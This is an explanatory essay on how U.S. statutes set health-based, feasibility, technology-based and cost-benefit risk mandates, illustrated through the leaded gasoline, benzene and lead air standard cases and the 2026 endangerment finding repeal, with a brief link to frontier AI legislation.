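# Health-based, feasibility, technology-based and cost-benefit mandates: how statutes tell agencies how much risk to allow, and which suits frontier AI

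## How a statute tells an agency how much risk to allow

When a legislature gives an agency power over a risk, it also specifies in the statute how strict the agency must be and what it may consider. These instructions are the agency's mandate. United States law has four main kinds. Under a health-based mandate, the agency must set its standard from health effects alone, without regard to cost or feasibility. Under a feasibility mandate, it must protect people as far as is technologically possible without threatening the industry's survival. Under a technology-based mandate, it must require what the best available or best-performing controls achieve. Under a cost-benefit mandate, it may regulate only where, or only as far as, the benefits justify the costs.

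In the 1970s, Congress wrote the best-known statutes that tell agencies how much risk to allow. They cover air, water, workplaces and chemicals, and courts have argued over their wording ever since. Legislators now have to choose among the same kinds of instructions for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill of July 2026, uses cost-benefit wording, defining mitigation as acceptable when benefits outweigh catastrophic risk.

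### From statute to rule

Congress can set a limit itself. In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, it banned the manufacture of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals, from 1979 onward, with room for exemptions. More often it leaves the decision to an agency. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), which does policy research for Congress, delegation lets members focus on "big picture" issues instead of debating every technical detail, and members may lack an agency's depth of expertise. Congress still keeps a good deal of control, because it can investigate the agency, repeal a rule or amend the statute behind it.

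Delegation also makes it easier to revise a limit as the science changes. The Clean Air Act, for instance, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

An agency must follow a set procedure to impose a limit. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies operate, sets the minimum procedure for most binding rules, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States. *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a guide from ATF, the federal firearms and explosives bureau, divides rulemaking into ten steps. The agency drafts a rule and approves it internally, then the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews the draft. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's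 official journal, and takes public comments for at least 30 days. Staff read the comments and write a final rule, which goes through internal approval and White House review again before publication.

This is the default, but Congress can write a different procedure into an agency's own statute. The *Standards* section of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act) lets anyone who objects to a proposed workplace standard request a public hearing, and it requires the Secretary of Labor to publish reasons for the final decision. The Toxic Substances Control Act now sets a longer process. EPA has up to a year to decide whether a chemical is a high priority, three years to evaluate its risk and two more to issue a final rule, for a total of up to six years before any extension.

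People whom the rule affects can then challenge it in court. Under the OSH Act, they have 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, judges check whether the agency stayed within its statutory authority, made reasonable and adequately explained choices, and followed the required procedure. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges use their own judgment to decide what a statute means, but they still owe agencies deference on policy and findings of fact, as the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights notes in *Loper Bright in Action* (2025). A judge therefore decides whether an agency may consider cost at all, but largely leaves it to the agency to determine whether a chemical kills eight people a year or twenty, provided the agency has evidence. The OSH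 Act makes the Secretary's determinations conclusive if "substantial evidence in the record considered as a whole" supports them.

### The parts of a mandate

A mandate has four working parts, which a statute may scatter over several sections.

The trigger finding is the finding of danger that an agency must make before it may regulate. Under section 108 of the Clean Air Act, EPA must judge that emissions of a pollutant contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Until 1977 the text covered a pollutant that "has an adverse effect" (U.S. Code, amendment notes). Congress changed it so that EPA could act on harm it foresaw, before the harm appeared. The Clean Water Act has almost no such trigger. It makes discharging any pollutant unlawful except in compliance with the Act (U.S. Code), so EPA need not first show that a particular factory's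 waste hurts anyone.

A statute also sets a target, which is the result the standard has to bring about. For toxic materials in the workplace, the target is that no employee suffers "material impairment of health or functional capacity", even with regular exposure over a whole working life. For water pollution, it is "reasonable further progress" toward eliminating the discharge of all pollutants. A workplace standard is therefore judged by workers' health, while a water standard can succeed by reducing discharges, even if no one has measured a change in anyone's health.

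Permitted considerations, the facts an agency may weigh in choosing a standard, can differ within one statute. Schierow (1994), in *Risk Analysis and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Environmental Regulations*, tabulated what EPA could consider under each of its main laws. Under the Clean Air Act, she listed risk alone for national air quality standards, but risk, technology and cost for emissions from new motor vehicles. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) explains that, under the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA first sets an unenforceable goal for a contaminant from health risk alone, and then an enforceable limit that reflects the best available technology and its cost.

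The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and so who loses when there is none. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act as it stood in the U.S. Code (2011), EPA could restrict an ordinary chemical only after finding "a reasonable basis to conclude" that it presented an unreasonable risk, so a chemical with no data stayed on the market. By contrast, the Act banned the manufacture of PCBs unless EPA found, on someone's petition, that an exemption would create no unreasonable risk and that there had been good-faith efforts to develop a substitute. A lack of data therefore kept PCBs off the market.

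The burden can also shift once a rule exists. Under the Clean Water Act, a plant owner who wants a looser limit must convince EPA that it would still require the most technology the owner can afford and bring reasonable progress toward zero discharge.

### Four phrases

Section 109 of the Clean Air Act contains the classic health-based mandate. EPA must set air quality standards that, "allowing an adequate margin of safety, are requisite to protect the public health". A margin of safety is extra strictness to cover harms that scientists suspect but have not proven. The mandate does not mention cost or technology, and the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* says the requirement applies "without consideration of costs".

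Section 6(b)(5) of the OSH Act also aims to protect health, but it is a feasibility mandate. The Secretary of Labor, acting through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), must choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no worker suffers material impairment. The Supreme Court ruled that "to the extent feasible" does not call for a cost-benefit analysis in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary.

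The Clean Water Act's mandate is technology-based. For many industrial pollutants, EPA must require the "best available technology economically achievable" for each class of plant. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has read this phrase to refer to "the single best-performing plant in an industrial field". EPA must also consider cost, the age of the equipment, the engineering involved and side effects such as energy use, but it has considerable discretion over how much weight to give each. The Institute of Medicine notes that where performance is uniformly inadequate across an industry, EPA may look beyond that industry's best plant and borrow a technology from a different industry.

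Until 2016, section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act set a cost-benefit standard with the phrase "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". EPA had to consider the chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes and the effects on the economy, small business and innovation, and then use the "least burdensome requirements" that gave adequate protection. The word "unreasonable" matters most, because a risk is unreasonable only in comparison with what people get in return for bearing it. The federal pesticide statute makes this comparison explicit by defining unreasonable adverse effects in terms of the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide.

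The same phrase can set different mandates, however, depending on the rest of the statute. In 2016 Congress kept "unreasonable risk" but changed the text around it. EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", and it considers costs and benefits only when choosing among restrictions (U.S. Code).

People also disagree about where to draw the lines between the kinds of mandate. *Only Two Statutory Provisions Protecting Health, Safety, and the Environment*, a chart by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, classifies 11 of 31 provisions as technology-based, 10 as effects-based and only two as requiring cost-benefit analysis. It puts the OSH Act with the technology-based statutes and the Toxic Substances Control Act under "multi-factor balancing", which covers statutes that permit cost-benefit analysis without requiring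 it. Both choices have some basis, since feasibility does depend on equipment and the old section 6 listed factors without a formula for combining them. Schierow likewise found no provision in EPA's statutes that required a calculation of net benefits, although she thought some of the weighing language might imply one. Still, feasibility and technology-based mandates are worth separating because they give different answers whenever an industry could do better than its best plant does today.

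### One hazard, four answers

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose one industry's factories release a toxic vapor that kills 20 people a year, and an agency has already made its trigger finding. Engineers offer four levels of control beyond doing nothing. The best plants already operate at level 2. Level 3 is the strictest that the industry as a whole could install and survive. Level 4 means replacing the chemical process, which would put most of the firms out of business. The agency's scientists have concluded that protecting public health with a margin of safety requires keeping deaths below 0.5 a year.

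To compare deaths with dollars, the agency uses the value of a statistical life, which puts a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death, not on any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $120 a year to lower their own yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $12 million to prevent an average of one death a year, so the value of a statistical life is $12 million. According to Schierow, analysts can put dollar values on health effects either by studying what people will pay to avoid a hazard or by adding up direct costs such as medical care, lost salary and years of work lost to early death. EPA's guidelines, which the Institute of Medicine quotes, recommend willingness to pay because in theory it captures everything people care about in the trade-off. The guidelines describe the calculation as a test of whether the people who gain from a rule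 could compensate those who lose by it, though nobody has to pay the compensation.

| Control level | Deaths a year | Cost a year | Value of deaths avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 8 | $30M | $144M | $114M |
| 2 | 4 | $100M | $192M | $92M |
| 3 | 2 | $240M | $216M | −$24M |
| 4 | 0.1 | $900M | $239M | −$661M |

Under a cost-benefit mandate, the agency picks level 1, which has the largest net benefit. Level 2 would save four more lives, worth $48 million, but would cost an extra $70 million. Under a technology-based mandate, the agency picks level 2 because the best plants already meet it. A feasibility mandate leads to level 3, and a health-based mandate leads to level 4, the only level that leaves fewer than 0.5 deaths. Depending on the mandate, the same facts can therefore lead to standards that differ by as much as 7.9 deaths and $870 million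 a year.

The result under a cost-benefit mandate also depends on the statute's wording. If benefits must only exceed costs, both levels pass, including level 2, with benefits of $192 million and costs of $100 million. The agency has to choose level 1 over level 2 only if it must stop where the next step would cost more than the benefits it adds.

Now change one input at a time and leave everything else as it was.

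| Change | Health-based | Feasibility | Technology-based | Cost-benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten times as many deaths at every level | No listed level | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Level 3 equipment fails to work | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One plant reaches level 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Value of a statistical life is $20M | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Health target is under 5 deaths a year | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
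| No deaths at any level | 0 | No rule | 2 | 0 |

If the vapor is ten times as deadly, the net benefit of level 3 rises to $1.92 billion, compared with $1.82 billion at level 2 and $1.49 billion at level 4, so the cost-benefit answer moves up two levels. Even level 4 now leaves one death a year, so under a health-based mandate the agency would have to set a limit that no known control meets. The feasibility and technology-based answers stay the same, because a higher death count does not change what the equipment can do or what the best plants have installed.

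By contrast, if the level 3 controls fail in practice, the feasibility answer falls to level 2, which is then the strictest workable level. The other three answers stay the same because they do not depend on those controls.

Each mandate requires the agency to estimate something different. To set a health-based standard, the agency must estimate the harm that remains under strict controls and judge how much harm is acceptable. For a feasibility standard, it must predict whether controls will work across an industry and how much firms can afford. For a technology-based standard, it must survey what the best plants do now. A cost-benefit standard requires the most information, because the agency must estimate deaths and costs at every level it might set and put a monetary value on the deaths avoided.

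The survey of existing plants is the easiest of these estimates to get right, though the Institute of Medicine points out that EPA might know the ages of only some of an industry's facilities. Deaths are harder to estimate. Schierow reports that the National Academy of Sciences identified 50 choices in risk analysis that science alone cannot settle, such as which animal species to rely on when two give different results. In the invented case, the cost-benefit answer moves from level 1 to level 2 if the true death toll is about one and a half times the estimate, and to level 3 at about six times. The health-based answer is somewhat less sensitive to error, because level 4 meets its target until the toll reaches five times the estimate.

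Cost estimates can also be too high. The Institute of Medicine cites analyses suggesting that innovation often makes compliance cheaper than an agency expected when it wrote the rule. If level 2 turned out to cost $50 million a year instead of $100 million, its net benefit would be $142 million and it would replace level 1 as the cost-benefit choice.

The two mandates whose limits stayed the same when deaths rose tenfold give different results in the last row of the table, where the vapor turns out to be harmless. Under wording like the Clean Water Act's, the factories would still have to meet level 2, because the limit is based on what good plants achieve, not on whether the vapor makes anyone ill. Under the OSH Act there would be no standard. Section 3(8) of that Act, which the U.S. Supreme Court has read together with section 6(b)(5), defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary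 or appropriate" to make work safe or healthful, and no standard is necessary against a harmless vapor. OSHA therefore needs the death estimate to show that there is a danger before it compares control levels.

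## How much evidence of danger an agency needs before it may act

Agencies often have to decide while scientists still disagree about whether a substance hurts anyone at ordinary levels of exposure. Two rulings shaped American law on how much evidence of danger an agency needs before it may act. In 1976, a federal appeals court let EPA cut the lead in gasoline before anyone had proved that lead from car exhaust made people ill. In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because OSHA had not shown that the existing limit left workers in significant danger.

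### Leaded gasoline and "will endanger"

Refiners began adding lead compounds to gasoline in 1923 to raise its octane rating. By the mid-1970s, about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead, and car exhaust produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA control or ban any fuel additive whose emission products "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973, EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of their gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. Refiners and additive makers sued, and the D.C. Circuit decided the case in 1976 as *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

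Both sides agreed that lead is toxic in high doses and that people absorb some of it from the air. They disagreed about how much people absorb and whether that amount does any harm. Exhaust was only one source of lead. The average adult absorbed 20 to 30 micrograms a day from food, and some children ate old lead paint. A blood test cannot show which source the lead came from. Scientists had no unexposed group to compare with, because everyone breathed the same air. Heavy exhaust had also been around for only 15 to 20 years, too short to show the effects of a lifetime's exposure.

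EPA therefore combined several kinds of evidence. It treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, although clear symptoms of poisoning appear at 80 to 100. It then calculated how much airborne lead, on top of an average diet, would raise a typical adult's blood lead to that level. The air in parts of the larger cities already contained that much. In two laboratory studies that accounted for diet, volunteers absorbed about as much lead from the air as EPA had calculated.

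Surveys of the general population gave weaker support. The Seven Cities Study found few adults with blood lead levels above 40, and New Yorkers had less lead in their blood than Philadelphians despite breathing more of it. EPA gave more weight to comparisons within a single city or neighborhood, where diets varied less and blood lead did rise with air lead. It also hypothesized that young children were swallowing lead from exhaust that had settled in street dust, since about half of children aged one to three eat things that are not food.

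A panel of the court first struck the rule down. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of that decision, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted factual support for the claims that exhaust adds a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount causes a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four.

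Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, reasoned that in the ordinary meaning of "endanger", a danger can exist without any injury, as when a hurricane endangers a town and then misses it. He also compared the fuel provision with section 108 of the same Act, which at that time covered only pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health. He inferred from the different wording that Congress wanted EPA to act on fuel additives with less proof.

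The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected any fixed threshold of probability. He wrote that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can also endanger the public. The risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

Read literally, this is a test of expected harm. If *p* is the probability of the harm and *H* is its size, an agency may act when *p* × *H* reaches some threshold *k*. If *k* were ten expected poisonings, a 1-in-10 chance of 100 poisonings would be enough, and so would a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100,000. Under Ethyl's test, EPA could not act in either case, because the harm would probably never happen.

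Wright never gave *k* a value, and in a footnote he limited the principle for very unlikely harms and for trivial ones. His court had earlier allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to give only minimal consideration to the worst kind of reactor accident because it was so unlikely. Even a certain harm might be too trivial to justify regulation.

Wright relied on *Reserve Mining* (1975), in which another appeals court considered a company's discharge of asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. No one had proven that swallowing the fibers caused cancer, but that court still found that the discharge endangered health. Because the risk was remote, it gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering an immediate halt. Wright pointed out that EPA, too, had chosen a gradual reduction over a ban. On this view, the strength of the evidence affects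 both whether the agency may act and how drastic the remedy should be.

The companies also argued that EPA could rely only on facts and could consider only the effects of lead from exhaust. Wright answered that EPA could draw conclusions from incomplete data and suspected relationships, though not from "hunches or wild guesses". On the second point, he imagined that exhaust alone produced a blood lead level of 30, which would be harmless, and that food added another 30. The total of 60 would definitely threaten health. If EPA had to show that each source was dangerous by itself, it could never regulate either one.

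The majority asked only whether EPA's decision had a rational basis in the evidence. Wright added that the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead on the same record of more than 10,000 pages. The ruling therefore allowed EPA to act on uncertain evidence but did not require it to.

### The dissent

In a dissent joined by two other judges in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Wilkey agreed that EPA could consider other sources of lead. But he wanted evidence that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead and that this amount caused a significant health hazard. He wrote that all "true risk assessment is based on facts and nothing else," and argued that the only convincing proof of future harm was past harm, either during 50 years of leaded gasoline use or in the laboratory.

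He found support elsewhere in the government. Every department EPA asked to comment on its early health case had criticized it. The White House science office saw no correlation between airborne lead and blood lead at the levels found in American communities, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare saw "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public's health.

EPA then turned to newer studies, several of which it received only in October or November 1973. It published its final health document on the same day as the rule. Wilkey counted one substantive critique of the draft, from the additive maker Nalco, while at least 218 parties had commented at an earlier stage. The majority replied that EPA had made the new information available well before it issued the rule.

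The complaint about procedure is the more persuasive part of the dissent, because EPA had lost the argument over its first set of studies and outside scientists had little chance to test the second. Wilkey's demand for proof of past harm is harder to defend for a slow poison, because people have already been exposed by the time the proof exists. But he did identify a weakness in the majority's approach, which is that judges have little basis for saying an agency got the danger wrong if the same record can support either decision.

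### The 1977 amendment

Congress took the majority's side in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977. The fuel provision had said "will endanger". It now lets EPA regulate a fuel whose emissions contribute to pollution that, in the Administrator's judgment, "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. The new wording settled the main disputes in *Ethyl*: EPA may act on harm it foresees, the finding involves judgment, and one source need not be dangerous by itself. The House committee's report on the bill endorsed the ruling by name.

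Congress also put the phrase into other parts of the Act, including section 108 on air quality standards and section 202 on new vehicles. The change to section 108 went further than *Ethyl* had, because Wright had read the old section as requiring proof of actual harm and had called it "not a precautionary statute at all". But the word "reasonably" requires grounds for predicting harm, so a bare possibility is not enough.

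### Benzene and significant risk

Benzene, an industrial chemical and an ingredient of gasoline, causes leukemia and other blood diseases at high exposures. In 1971, OSHA limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over a working day, and in February 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm.

OSHA made the cut under its general policy on carcinogens, which was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit at the lowest feasible level. It asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. Stevens (1980) observed in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* that, under this policy, it did not matter whether there was any evidence of a leukemia risk at 10 ppm.

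There was very little such evidence. A study of two Ohio rubber-film plants found at least five times the expected rate of leukemia. But an early report on it had understated the workers' exposures, and OSHA later accepted that the study did not show a risk below 25 ppm. Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected, and those three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because the three had probably worked with other possible carcinogens and no workers with much higher exposures had died of leukemia. An industry witness estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that estimate but said the data did not allow it to calculate its own.

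The costs were easier to estimate. OSHA expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on first-year operations and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would have lower exposures. At oil refineries that made benzene, the initial cost was $82,000 for each of 300 workers.

The Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four, but the five did not all agree on why. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices behind the result. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had left too much of the decision to OSHA.

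The plurality relied on section 3(8) of the OSH Act, which allows only standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe or healthful work. Stevens reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, since people don't call driving or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. Before OSHA may decide what is feasible, it must therefore find that the workplace poses a significant risk that a new standard would reduce. Employers used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, so Stevens thought OSHA's policy would let it impose enormous costs for little benefit.

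He also pointed to a change Congress made while drafting the Act. An early version would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health, and Senator Peter Dominick asked whether that included mosquito bites in Florida. The final text covers only "material" impairment.

The plurality placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show with substantial evidence that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not presented a significant risk. OSHA's policy had put the burden on industry to prove that some level was safe. When the data are too poor to prove either claim, the limit stays at 10 ppm under the plurality's rule but drops to 1 ppm under OSHA's policy.

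The plurality gave two examples to show how large a risk must be to count as significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapor that contained 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it.

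The water example gives the risk from a single drink and the benzene example the risk from repeated exposure, so the millionfold difference between their odds is misleading. Someone who took five such drinks a day for 45 years would take about 82,000 in all, for a total risk of roughly one in 12,000. That is only about 12 times smaller than the risk in the benzene example. If all 226 million Americans of 1980 drank that much, the water would kill about 400 of them a year. An agency that looks only at one person's odds could miss a large number of deaths when many people face a small risk.

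The plurality did not require certainty. It said the significant-risk requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and it let OSHA make cautious assumptions about carcinogens if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the plurality had invented a requirement not in the Act. He argued that workers would now bear the burden of uncertainty when science could not measure a risk.

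In September 1987, OSHA issued a new benzene rule with the same 1 ppm limit. This time it had a quantified risk assessment that drew on a longer follow-up of the Ohio rubber-film workers. OSHA estimated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 ppm. Even the risk at 1 ppm was about ten times the plurality's one-in-a-thousand example, but OSHA could not set the limit lower than was feasible.

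The Court's demand for evidence therefore delayed the eventual limit by more than nine years without changing it. If OSHA's later estimate was right, Marshall's warning about who would bear the uncertainty was correct in this case. But OSHA could not have known that in 1978, and a policy of always choosing the lowest feasible limit would also have applied to chemicals that turned out to pose almost no risk.

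### Whether the rulings conflict

The rulings interpret different statutes. "Endanger" suggests a threat, while "reasonably necessary or appropriate" suggests an existing problem to fix. The standard of review also differed, since Wright asked only for a rational basis, whereas the OSH Act requires substantial evidence.

But the difference in wording does not fully explain the results. EPA had interpreted "will endanger" to mean "presents a significant risk of harm", and Wright accepted that interpretation. Four years later, the benzene plurality demanded a finding of significant risk, a test with almost the same wording. The agencies' evidence was very different, however. EPA had tried to show that people were already absorbing worrying amounts of lead from the air, while OSHA had relied on a presumption that made evidence about current exposures unnecessary.

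This largely reconciles the cases. An agency may act on incomplete evidence about the risk people actually face, but it may not replace that evidence with a general assumption. The plurality's tolerance for cautious assumptions and Wright's warning against guesses both fit this reading.

The benzene rule would still have had a better chance under *Ethyl*. Cancer is a severe harm, and many scientists accepted that even a tiny dose of a carcinogen might cause it. In *Reserve Mining*, an unproven medical theory had been enough to justify action. The D.C. Circuit in *Ethyl* also cited earlier OSHA cases to support its approach, including one that upheld a vinyl chloride limit set at the lowest detectable level, based on mouse studies. So in 1976 the majority thought that EPA and OSHA had similar freedom to act under uncertainty. The benzene ruling later took some of that freedom away from OSHA.

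The remaining conflict is over severity. Under *Ethyl*, an agency can act on a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. The benzene plurality had no reason to consider how the required probability should change if a single event could kill thousands, because the harm in that case was always one worker's death. The benzene ruling also left the precautionary reading of the Clean Air Act in place. In the same year, the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's air quality standard for lead in *Lead Industries* without requiring the agency to prove that harm was certain.

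### The greenhouse gas finding and its repeal

The 1977 wording later became the basis for federal climate rules on cars. Under section 202, EPA sets standards for emissions from new vehicles that contribute to pollution meeting the test in that wording. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that EPA could not refuse to regulate them for policy reasons unrelated to that test.

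EPA made the trigger finding in December 2009. It concluded that six greenhouse gases together endanger the health and welfare of current and future generations, and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to the problem. States and companies argued that the science was too uncertain and that EPA had not said how much warming would be dangerous. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, relying on *Ethyl*, rejected both arguments and held that EPA did not need to set a numerical threshold of harm. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision.

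On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed the endangerment finding and, with it, all of its greenhouse gas rules for new vehicles and engines. EPA's fact sheet *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes the finding as the basis for those rules. The repeal covers past and future model years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It leaves in place vehicle limits on other pollutants and greenhouse gas limits on factories and power plants, according to *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

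According to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* (2026), EPA based the repeal on a new interpretation of section 202, that it does not authorize vehicle standards to address global climate change. *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards* (Nashashibi, 2026) adds that EPA cited the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance.

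This ground concerns the kind of danger the statute covers, while *Ethyl* was about how much evidence of danger is enough. A court could uphold the repeal without deciding how strong the evidence on warming is or changing how much proof EPA needs for an ordinary pollutant. Since *Loper Bright*, judges also defer less to EPA's interpretation of the statute than they did in 1976, when Wright gave it "great deference".

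EPA has begun to extend the argument to power plants. In September 2026, it repealed part of its 2024 carbon rules for these plants, mainly on technical and cost grounds. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), the agency also proposed to withdraw the 2015 findings behind its power plant rules, using reasoning from the vehicle repeal. Public comments on that proposal are due by November 2.

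The first challenge to the vehicle repeal reached the D.C. Circuit on February 18, the day EPA published the repeal. On April 22 the court put off scheduling the main briefs until it had dealt with preliminary motions, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by an opponent of the 2009 finding. In June, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that environmental and health groups had also objected to the procedure EPA followed. The main briefs were still unscheduled in mid-August, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a post on a website critical of climate policy. On October 5 a panel refused a group of young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal, according to *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026), so it remains in force while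 the case continues.

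## Setting the standard from health alone

After EPA finds that a pollutant endangers public health, it must choose a number for the national air quality standard based on health effects alone. The 1978 lead standard is a useful example because EPA published each step of its calculation and the lead industry challenged several of them in court.

EPA had planned to control airborne lead through its gasoline rule and limits on certain factories, without a national air standard. In 1975 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to make EPA treat lead as a pollutant that needed one, and won. EPA proposed a limit of 1.5 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air in December 1977 and adopted it in October 1978.

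### From a child's blood to a limit on air

EPA started with lead's effects on people and worked back to a limit for lead in the air. According to its *National Primary and Secondary Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (1978), the agency first identified children aged one to five as the group most sensitive to lead, because it affects them at lower levels than it does adults and because they swallow contaminated dust and soil when they play. EPA also worried about pregnant women and fetuses but lacked the evidence to decide whether they were at greater risk than young children.

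Next, EPA had to decide which effect to prevent. For each effect, its scientific review listed the lowest blood lead level, in micrograms per deciliter (a tenth of a liter), at which researchers had seen that effect in young children.

| Blood lead | Effect |
|---|---|
| 10 | Lead inhibits an enzyme that the body uses to make heme |
| 15–20 | Protoporphyrin builds up in red blood cells |
| 40 | Anemia |
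| 50–60 | Cognitive deficits and damage to peripheral nerves |
| 80–100 | Symptoms of severe brain damage |

Heme is the part of hemoglobin that carries oxygen. Cells make it by combining iron with protoporphyrin. Lead blocks that step, and an early sign is a buildup of protoporphyrin. In its 1977 proposal, EPA treated the first detectable buildup as harmful. Ten commenters objected that protoporphyrin was not itself toxic at these levels and that the children still made enough heme. EPA partly accepted the objection, deciding that the buildup became harmful only at higher levels. It set the maximum safe blood lead level for an individual child at 30 micrograms per deciliter. That was below the threshold for anemia, further below the threshold for nerve damage, and no higher than the level at which the Center for Disease Control considered a child overexposed.

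Children who breathe the same air do not all have the same blood lead, so EPA then needed a population average that would keep its target of 99.5 percent of them below 30. Blood lead follows a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the individual values form a bell curve. The share of children below 30 is Φ(ln(30/*m*) / ln *s*), where *m* is the geometric mean, *s* is the geometric standard deviation (a measure of how widely children differ) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *s* is 1.3, a mean of 15 puts the cutoff about 2.6 standard deviations above the middle of the curve, so roughly 0.5 percent of children exceed it. EPA counted about 20 million children under five. If they all had this distribution, about 100,000 would still exceed what EPA called the maximum safe level.

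Air was only one source of lead, so EPA subtracted 12 micrograms for food, paint, water and other sources. It based this figure partly on studies of children in places with little lead in the air, whose average blood lead ranged from 10.2 to 14.4. That left 3 micrograms for air. EPA estimated that each microgram of lead per cubic meter of air added about 2 micrograms to each deciliter of a child's blood. Two studies of adults had found ratios of 1.7 and 1.8, and a study of children near an Idaho smelter had found 1.95.

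The rest was arithmetic: (15 − 12) ÷ 2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter.

The subtraction makes the answer very sensitive to the inputs. The next table shows the result of changing one input at a time, using alternatives that EPA or its critics discussed.

| Change | Limit on air lead |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| Maximum safe level is 35 instead of 30 | 2.75 |
| 98.7 percent of children stay below 30 | 2.35 |
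| Other sources contribute 10 | 2.5 |
| Other sources contribute 12.7 | 1.15 |
| Air-to-blood ratio is 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Spread between children (*s*) is 1.4 | About 0.3 |
| Spread between children (*s*) is 1.5 | No limit works |

In the last row, the average would have to fall to about 10.6, which is less than the 12 micrograms that EPA attributed to other sources, so the target could not be met even with perfectly clean air. The last row's scenario was a realistic possibility, because data from New York City consistently showed a spread of 1.4 to 1.5. EPA kept 1.3 because it attributed some of the variation to measurement error.

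EPA also chose the figure of 12 micrograms. It believed that in many groups of children the other sources alone contributed more than 15, but it distinguished between what those sources actually added and what it would attribute to them when setting the standard. It explained that a larger figure would produce an "exceptionally stringent standard" without addressing the principal source of exposure. So even with a maximum safe level, EPA had to make judgments that could not be resolved by toxicology, and some of them loosened the limit.

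### Why cost and feasibility do not count

Twenty industry commenters had asked for a limit of 5 micrograms. The Lead Industries Association, a trade group with 78 members, and the St. Joe Minerals Corporation took EPA to court. Judge Wright, who had written the *Ethyl* opinion on leaded gasoline, upheld the standard for the D.C. Circuit.

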